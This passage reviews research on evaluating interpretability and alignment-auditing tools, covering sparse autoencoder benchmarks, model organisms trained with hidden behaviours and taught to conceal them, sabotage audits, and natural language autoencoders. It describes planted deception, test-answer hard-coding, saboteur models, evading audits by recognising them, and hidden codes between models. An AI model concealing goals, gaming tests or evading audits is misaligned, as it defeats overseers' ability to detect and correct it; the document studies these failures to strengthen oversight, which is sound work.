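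The *F1 score* measures whether latents are active at the right times. It compares each latent with the planted feature whose direction is most similar. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a feature appears 100 times, and its latent is active 80 times, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67. The SAE's score is the average over all its latents.

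The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on the matching score and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its other two scores fell, because it had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

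### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE matching settings of 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, though nobody knows these numbers for a real model. They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*, which is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

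In the more realistic version of Korznikov and colleagues' data, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the planted features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is partly because, in the distribution they chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a good deal of the data without recovering the rest.

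Differences in how common the features were can't explain all of the failure, because the same three designs also failed when every feature was equally common. They still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When thousands of directions share 100 dimensions, many sets of wrong directions can combine to give roughly the right activations.

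### Partly random SAEs on a real model

Researchers can't count recovered features in a real language model, so they use indirect scores. For an *interpretability* score, one language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the latent, a task where random guessing gets half right. *Sparse probing* tests whether one latent, or a few, can identify a concept such as a person's profession. *Causal editing* tests whether changing latents can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.

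Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could do on these tests if part of it were random. They built three baselines using activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B model. The first had a frozen decoder, whose directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. The second had a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The third had a frozen encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

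The best baseline nearly matched the fully trained SAE on each test. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures come from different baselines, however. The results for BatchTopK show that no single baseline did well on everything:

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
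|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing (one latent) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component that makes up 36% of its squared length. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which limits the learned component to less than 10%. Causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64, so the learned component does not account for most of the performance.

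Both decoder baselines had fully trained encoders, and some tests use only the encoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the sparse probing scores barely changed, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A random decoder therefore can't lower the interpretability or probing scores much, so the frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer comparison for those tests. That baseline did worse than the trained SAE on probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Chanin's fully random SAE scored lower than the trained one on every test.

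So the scores do measure something that SAEs learn, but an encoder with frozen random weights achieves much of the same improvement. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen encoder's 0.64 is a gain of 0.14, which is over 60% of the trained SAE's gain.

The experiment with planted features shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from mostly wrong directions. In the real experiments, partly random SAEs that could not have learned the right directions, or the right patterns of activity, did nearly as well as fully trained ones on one or more tests of whether latents are interpretable, identify concepts and allow precise edits. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an SAE has found real features. Neither experiment shows how many real features a trained SAE finds in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of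 evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". An SAE that misses most features may still be useful, for example to auditors looking for a planted behaviour, who may need only one informative latent.

Randomising the language model instead of the SAE gives a similar result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compared SAEs for trained language models with SAEs for models with random weights, and found similar interpretability and reconstruction scores in many settings. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still reflect patterns in the text. One commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the particular scoring procedure.

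Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that another SAE would find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of features closely matched features in that SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A match between two SAEs is weaker evidence than a match with a planted feature, since both SAEs could make the same mistake.

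### Which scores track the planted truth

Researchers can also use planted features to check the scores SAEs get on standard tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench-16k and ranked them by how well they recovered the planted features. Chanin then built synthetic versions of several standard tests, ranked the SAEs again by their scores on those, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is +1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

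Sparse probing tracked the matching score best. A typical synthetic task was to detect whether a particular feature, such as feature 1,347, or a combination of two or three features was active. On tasks using features common enough that the SAEs could be expected to learn them, the correlation with the matching score ranged from +0.48 to +0.87. But the test could be too easy to separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents and a single feature to detect, almost every SAE was over 99% accurate, although their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

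Two other tests did badly. *Targeted probe perturbation* switches off the latents most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks that other classes can still be recognised. At its standard setting of ten latents, its correlation with the matching score was −0.03. *Spurious correlation removal* takes a probe that has learned a misleading association, for example between profession and gender, and tests whether switching off the latents for gender removes it. Its correlation with the matching score was +0.65 with ten latents switched off and −0.64 with 500, so at the higher setting better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted features. Even with ten latents switched off, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

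Chanin could not check the interpretability score in this way, although interpretability is what people most want from an SAE, because planted features have no meaning for a language model to describe. Chanin also could not check causal editing, which requires a real language model to edit.

The correlations also depend on the synthetic data. Across three variants with different feature frequencies or strengths, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, and the correlation for sparse probing with a single feature ranged from +1.00 to zero. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between sparsity and the matching score on that variant. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

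### Whether planted features resemble real ones

Defenders of SAEs can reply that planted features may be unlike the features in a language model. Every feature in both synthetic datasets is a single straight direction, which may not be true of all concepts. The features in the dataset from Korznikov and colleagues are also independent of each other and unusually crowded. Two random directions in its 100 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations. An SAE that can't separate these planted features might still separate the features in Gemma.

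Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. That may be wrong, because a language model might learn to arrange its features so that those that often occur together interfere less than they would if placed at random. They also repeated their experiment on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka did worst. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was the best of the designs they tested on the same benchmark. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, and they did not test all the same designs. A poor result may therefore reflect an SAE's training as well as its design.

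Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard. SAEs rely on the assumption that features are directions, and a design that fails on data built to satisfy that assumption is unlikely to work on a real model. Like the microprocessor argument, this one holds only if the synthetic task is easier in every way that matters. They support the argument by showing that their data reproduces patterns already known from real models. For example, in both settings Matryoshka SAEs do well at probing despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAEs. This is evidence for the bridging assumption when researchers use the benchmark to compare designs. It is weaker evidence about what share of real features an SAE finds, because nobody has measured that share on a real model.

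Anyone who dismisses failures on planted features as too artificial to count must also dismiss successes on them. TopK recovered nearly all the planted features in the simplest dataset, but on Gemma its partly random versions remained competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the synthetic data. The evidence that sparse probing scores reflect how well an autoencoder recovers the true features also comes from planted features, so dismissing these tests removes the best available reason to trust any of the indirect scores.

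## Auditing tools tested on models with planted behaviours

In an *alignment audit*, auditors search a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, usually before its release. If they find nothing, the model may have no serious flaw, or they may have missed one. To find out how good auditors are, researchers test them on *model organisms*, which are models with unwanted behaviour that the researchers planted.

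Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a *blind auditing game* in 2025. A red team trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to keep this goal secret. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic later rebuilt the model using the same three stages of training, and reports that attempts to expose the copy's goal through conversation alone failed.

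Four teams are too few for comparing auditing methods, and people can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the human teams with AI agents, which have no memory of earlier attempts. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on new games.

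### Planting a behaviour and scoring the audit

Testing a tool on one hidden goal doesn't show whether it would find others. AuditBench has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. All are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The behaviours include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally, and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

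Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For *transcript distillation*, they told a Claude model to act out the behaviour, collected 3,000 of its conversations, added 3,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had tested PRISM-4 and noticed the behaviour. The documents only describe the behaviour, but Llama shows it when playing PRISM-4 after training on them.

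Other researchers use preference pairs. They collect two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and label the first as better. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then changes the model's weights to make the first response more likely relative to the second, without a separate reward model.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, when questioned, the document-trained AuditBench models initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. They therefore trained the models to conceal their behaviour. For half of them, they used supervised fine-tuning on conversations with the confessions edited out. For the other half, they used a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, the confession rate fell to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for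 transcript-trained ones.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model compares the guesses with the correct description and counts the audit as a success if any of them matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model in each configuration.

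Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. The score also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model without one, because every model in the benchmark has one.

### What the tools found in AuditBench

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Three of the tools let it use the target model in unusual ways, which might reveal the behaviour if the model had learned to hide it only in normal conversation. The agent could write the first words of the model's reply (*prefilling*), have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a piece of raw text (*text completion*). At first these tools did not help, and success rates were between 34.5% and 35.0%. The agent did much better when an auxiliary model wrote a large batch of varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results. Text completion then reached 58.0%, the best result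 for any tool, while user messages reached 53.2% and prefilling 51.6%.

Text completion's 58.0% success rate is an average of very different results. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits when the concealment training was supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% when it was KTO. Because the benchmark contains equal numbers of document-trained and transcript-trained models, it must have averaged about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

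Text completion probably works well on document-trained models because they learned the behaviour from raw text and tend to produce similar text when continuing a passage. But nobody will have trained a real model on 40,000 documents describing its hidden behaviour. To the extent that text completion works by recovering such documents, its success depends on how the experimenters made the test case, which is the same weakness as that of a lie detector that responds to the instruction to lie.

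Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped less. Sheshadri and colleagues tried SAEs and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words). They also tried the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there, and *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty. On document-trained models with supervised concealment training, the agent succeeded in 46.9% of audits on average with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered its success rate by between three and four percentage points.

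Some individual results were more encouraging. One document-trained model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this with chat in only 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 with an SAE, because latents related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with text completion using batches of prompts.

### When the agent misses the evidence

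Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on the target models, then gave a judge model the output and a description of the true behaviour. The judge classified each piece of output by whether it revealed the behaviour or would at least point an auditor towards it. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this discrepancy the *tool-to-agent gap*.

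Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Tools can also distract an agent. Models under honesty steering often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those claims. Its success rate with honesty steering was 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

In other audits, agents had the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Agents saw an SAE latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

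The judge had an easier task than the agent because it knew the answer. Someone who knows that a model cheats on programming tests can easily see why a latent about programming formats matters, whereas an auditor has to pick that latent out from a long list. A tool's standalone score is therefore a good guide to its usefulness only if people or agents who don't know the answer would recognise the same evidence.

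A similar problem affects Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes short *seed instructions* that describe situations to test. An auditor model uses each one to hold a conversation with the target model, simulating any software tools the target tries to use, and a judge model scores the transcript for concerning behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In AuditBench, agents with access to Petri's results succeeded in 30.9% of audits, slightly fewer than with chat alone. Petri's standard seeds mostly describe opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

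Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Petri on three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. They added two harmless versions to check for false accusations. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who reviews such transcripts in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

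Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri condensed thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. A model that recognised an audit could behave well until the audit ended, and Petri's audits are still fairly easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's coding audits pass for real use. The average score on their scale was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor model instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments.

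### The same behaviour planted in different ways

AuditBench's results vary greatly with how the researchers trained the models, but this may be partly because some models show their behaviour more strongly than others. A model that mentions submarines in nine out of ten conversations about the military gives a tool more to detect than one that does so in three out of ten. In the latest version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this difference. They planted the false beliefs about cakes, the fixation on submarines and a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until the models for each behaviour showed it in about the same share of relevant responses. Almost all the models were within six percentage points of the reference model for their behaviour. They also checked that the models rarely showed the behaviour in unrelated conversations,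 where an auditor could notice it without a special tool.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models from two base models of about a billion parameters each, using seven methods. Six of the methods further train a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, *integrated* training, they repeated the stage of the original model's training that used preference pairs, after altering some of the pairs to include the planted behaviour. They made another 96 models by *distillation*, in which a model that already shows the behaviour generates responses and a model built on the other base learns from them.

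Szablewski and colleagues then tried to read the behaviours using activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. In the main tests, they applied each method to the difference between the altered model's activations and the original model's. This makes the task easier, but auditors of a real model may have no earlier version to compare it with.

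Models that showed the same behaviour equally often differed widely in how easily auditing tools could identify it. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on trained models and 16.3% on distilled ones. The figure was 5.6% for models that had learned from a DPO-trained teacher. With oracles and steering, models with integrated training were almost always among the hardest to audit. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the auditing tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the cake models, so chance during training is unlikely to explain the variation.

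Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had already found a likely reason why more realistic training makes behaviours harder to read. They ran 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects on ordinary web text unrelated to those subjects. Within the first five tokens, the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, this difference translated into words such as "culinary". When every training example concerns one subject, the model apparently learns to represent that subject all the time.

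Integrated training should leave a weaker trace because the altered examples are mixed with many others. A distilled model learns from its teacher's normal responses, which may be less stylistically odd than the teacher's training data. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the trace, but dilution alone can't explain the results. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing in unrelated data lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

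### When the model will not explain itself

A tool may seem to reveal a hidden behaviour when the model would have disclosed it anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate the tool's contribution from the model's own disclosure. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts. Each copy follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which depends on one to four of the facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

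A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned only to answer yes or no. An auditing agent sees ten of a target model's decisions, along with the output of one tool or the model's own explanation, and infers a rule. A second language model uses that rule to predict the target model's decisions in 90 new cases.

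Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten example decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

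$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new case reveal. If the explanation states the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation.

The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the agent predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models in each column.

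| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to explain itself truthfully. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching reliably helped, improving accuracy by about three to five points. Gradients measure how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related way of tracing a decision back to the input.

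These two tools respond to how the model uses a fact. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Nearly half of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which fact it was. The logit lens therefore mostly showed what the model was reading about, which is much the same whatever rule the model follows.

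The advantage of looking inside the model was still small. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, without using the model's internals. The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed the rule was a decision tree, whereas a real auditor would not know what form a hidden rule takes. But the test also favoured gradients, because every fact that mattered appeared in the input under its own label.

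Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures are informative because a tool that can't find a simple rule is unlikely to find a subtle one. In retests reported in *How to train your model organism*, however, a sample of 80 Pando models with no explanation training scored only about 86% as high as the original Gemma on a test of conversation. After the models were retrained with DPO, the logit lens tended to improve most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its failures may therefore have come from damage to the test models.

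### Planted and natural behaviours

Because planted behaviours have known answers, researchers can repeat an audit hundreds of times, score it, and use the scores to improve a tool and show that the new version is better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a redesigned version of honesty steering, a tool that did badly in AuditBench. An agent using the new version found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of audits of document-trained models, compared with 35 to 39% using the original. The test covered only these models, which are the easier half of AuditBench.

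A behaviour that arises in ordinary training may also be stored differently from a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a concerning behaviour emerges more diffusely, and the traces left by narrow fine-tuning support this worry. The damage to the Pando models suggests that planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Since the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

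Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways, and not drawing conclusions from any one model alone. This would expose a tool that works for only one training method, as text completion largely does. But all the behaviours in the collection would still be planted.

Anthropic built a red-teaming agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. The same agent also found behaviours in the Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, which confirms that such an agent can find natural behaviours. However, its success rate on Claude 4 can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many behaviours it missed.

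Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a tool on both known and unknown behaviours. They fine-tuned a small fraction of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behaviour. They expected a model to learn the behaviour more readily if it already had a hidden tendency towards it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, but the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

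Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to. Another team had discovered this flaw through a large automated search for prompts that trigger strange behaviour. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out angrily at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level seen after full training. Angry outbursts and hard-drug recommendations stayed at 0%.

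This is closer to a target case than a planted behaviour is, because the flaw arose naturally and a separate method supplied the answer. But that method could find the flaw, and auditors most need help with flaws that a large search misses. The search also can't prove that the model never gets angry or recommends drugs. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their own method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and auditors can use it only for behaviours they have already thought of.

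## Translating a model's internal state into text

Probes and sparse autoencoders output numbers. Researchers have recently trained language models to turn activations into ordinary English instead. Auditors find this output much easier to read, but they can't check most of it, because they use these tools to learn things about a model that its inputs and outputs don't reveal.

### Oracles trained on known answers

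An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model they want to study. Each question contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers take an activation list $v$ from the model under study, rescale it, and add it to the oracle's own activations $h$ at a placeholder:

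$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in words, as it would answer any other question.

The oracle's training requires questions with right answers, and Karvonen and colleagues took the answers from the texts that produced the activations. In some examples, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) gave an assistant a personality, and the oracle had to describe the assistant's tone. In others, the oracle had to say whether a film review was positive, or predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The full training set had about a million examples.

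An auditor who asks about a hidden goal wants an answer that isn't in any text. Using an oracle to get that answer assumes that training it to recover facts from a text also teaches it to recover other things that the activations encode. But the oracle may have learned only *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader of the text could. Such an oracle would do well on its known-answer questions but couldn't reveal a hidden goal.

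Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies reading the same activations. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Since the facts were only in the models' weights, text inversion can't explain these answers. The oracles do generalise, and they also found secrets planted in other models, but most of their answers about the invented people were wrong. Some of the errors may come from the fine-tuned models, which often failed to use the same facts when the researchers rephrased a question.

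Oracles also rarely indicate when they are guessing. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Asked to name a secret word, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With the filter, it answered only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were correct. However, the 94.3% was measured on cases with known answers, and an oracle that has learned a wrong association could repeat the same mistake ten times.

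### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without any right answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives one activation list and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation list. With $h$ for the original activations, $z$ for the description and $R(z)$ for the reconstruction, training minimises

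$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation list $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2\right]}$$

Researchers also score sparse autoencoders by explained variance, but an NLA has English text where a sparse autoencoder has latents.

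An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when it receives a list of activations in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a *warm start*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

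During the reinforcement learning that followed, the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation list, and training made it more likely to write the kind that led to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helped keep the text readable. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

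Unlike an oracle, the verbaliser doesn't receive a question that could suggest an answer. If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes just because the idea is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by about ten percentage points. A verbaliser mentioning Russian unprompted is better evidence, though the verbaliser is also a language model and can guess.

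### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. But the loss only measures how closely the activation reconstructed from a description matches the original, not whether the description is true. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

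*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. In the paper's example, a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the reconstruction just as good, and replacing it with a false claim would affect the score only by changing the reconstructed numbers.

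In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B to test how much individual claims affect the reconstruction. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction depended much more on the general subject of the text than on its details.

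Dingeto also built texts from templates so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements by the verbaliser, which worked as a private code. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of the coded statements made no difference, while true statements still helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording carried little hidden information. These tests could miss a code that consists of a false claim, because an accurate translation would preserve the claim.

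Reconstruction can also improve while descriptions become less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on a small Qwen model and tested them on questions with known answers. One test was whether a description revealed the period a book was written in, and another was whether it mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Both scores rose over the first 100 training steps, then fell over the next 400 while reconstruction kept improving.

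### Checking descriptions against the input

Auditors can easily catch some false claims because they have the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call invented details *confabulation*. Given a passage about Korean historical records, their NLA named a source that the passage never mentions. They found that claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Removing a true claim also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The confabulation rate stayed roughly flat during training, although FVE rose.

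These checks cover claims about the input, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results on confabulation apply only to claims about the input. An auditor who trusts recurring claims about a model's intentions assumes that a rule that works for Korean history also works for intentions. A verbaliser might confabulate more about reasoning, where nothing in its training would correct a systematic mistake, and it could repeat that mistake at every token.

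Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims that a judge model could verify and a penalty for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Doing it only for a final 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests. The reward could not directly improve claims about the model's reasoning, since the judge could not verify them.

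### Confirmation after the fact

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing them in other ways. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

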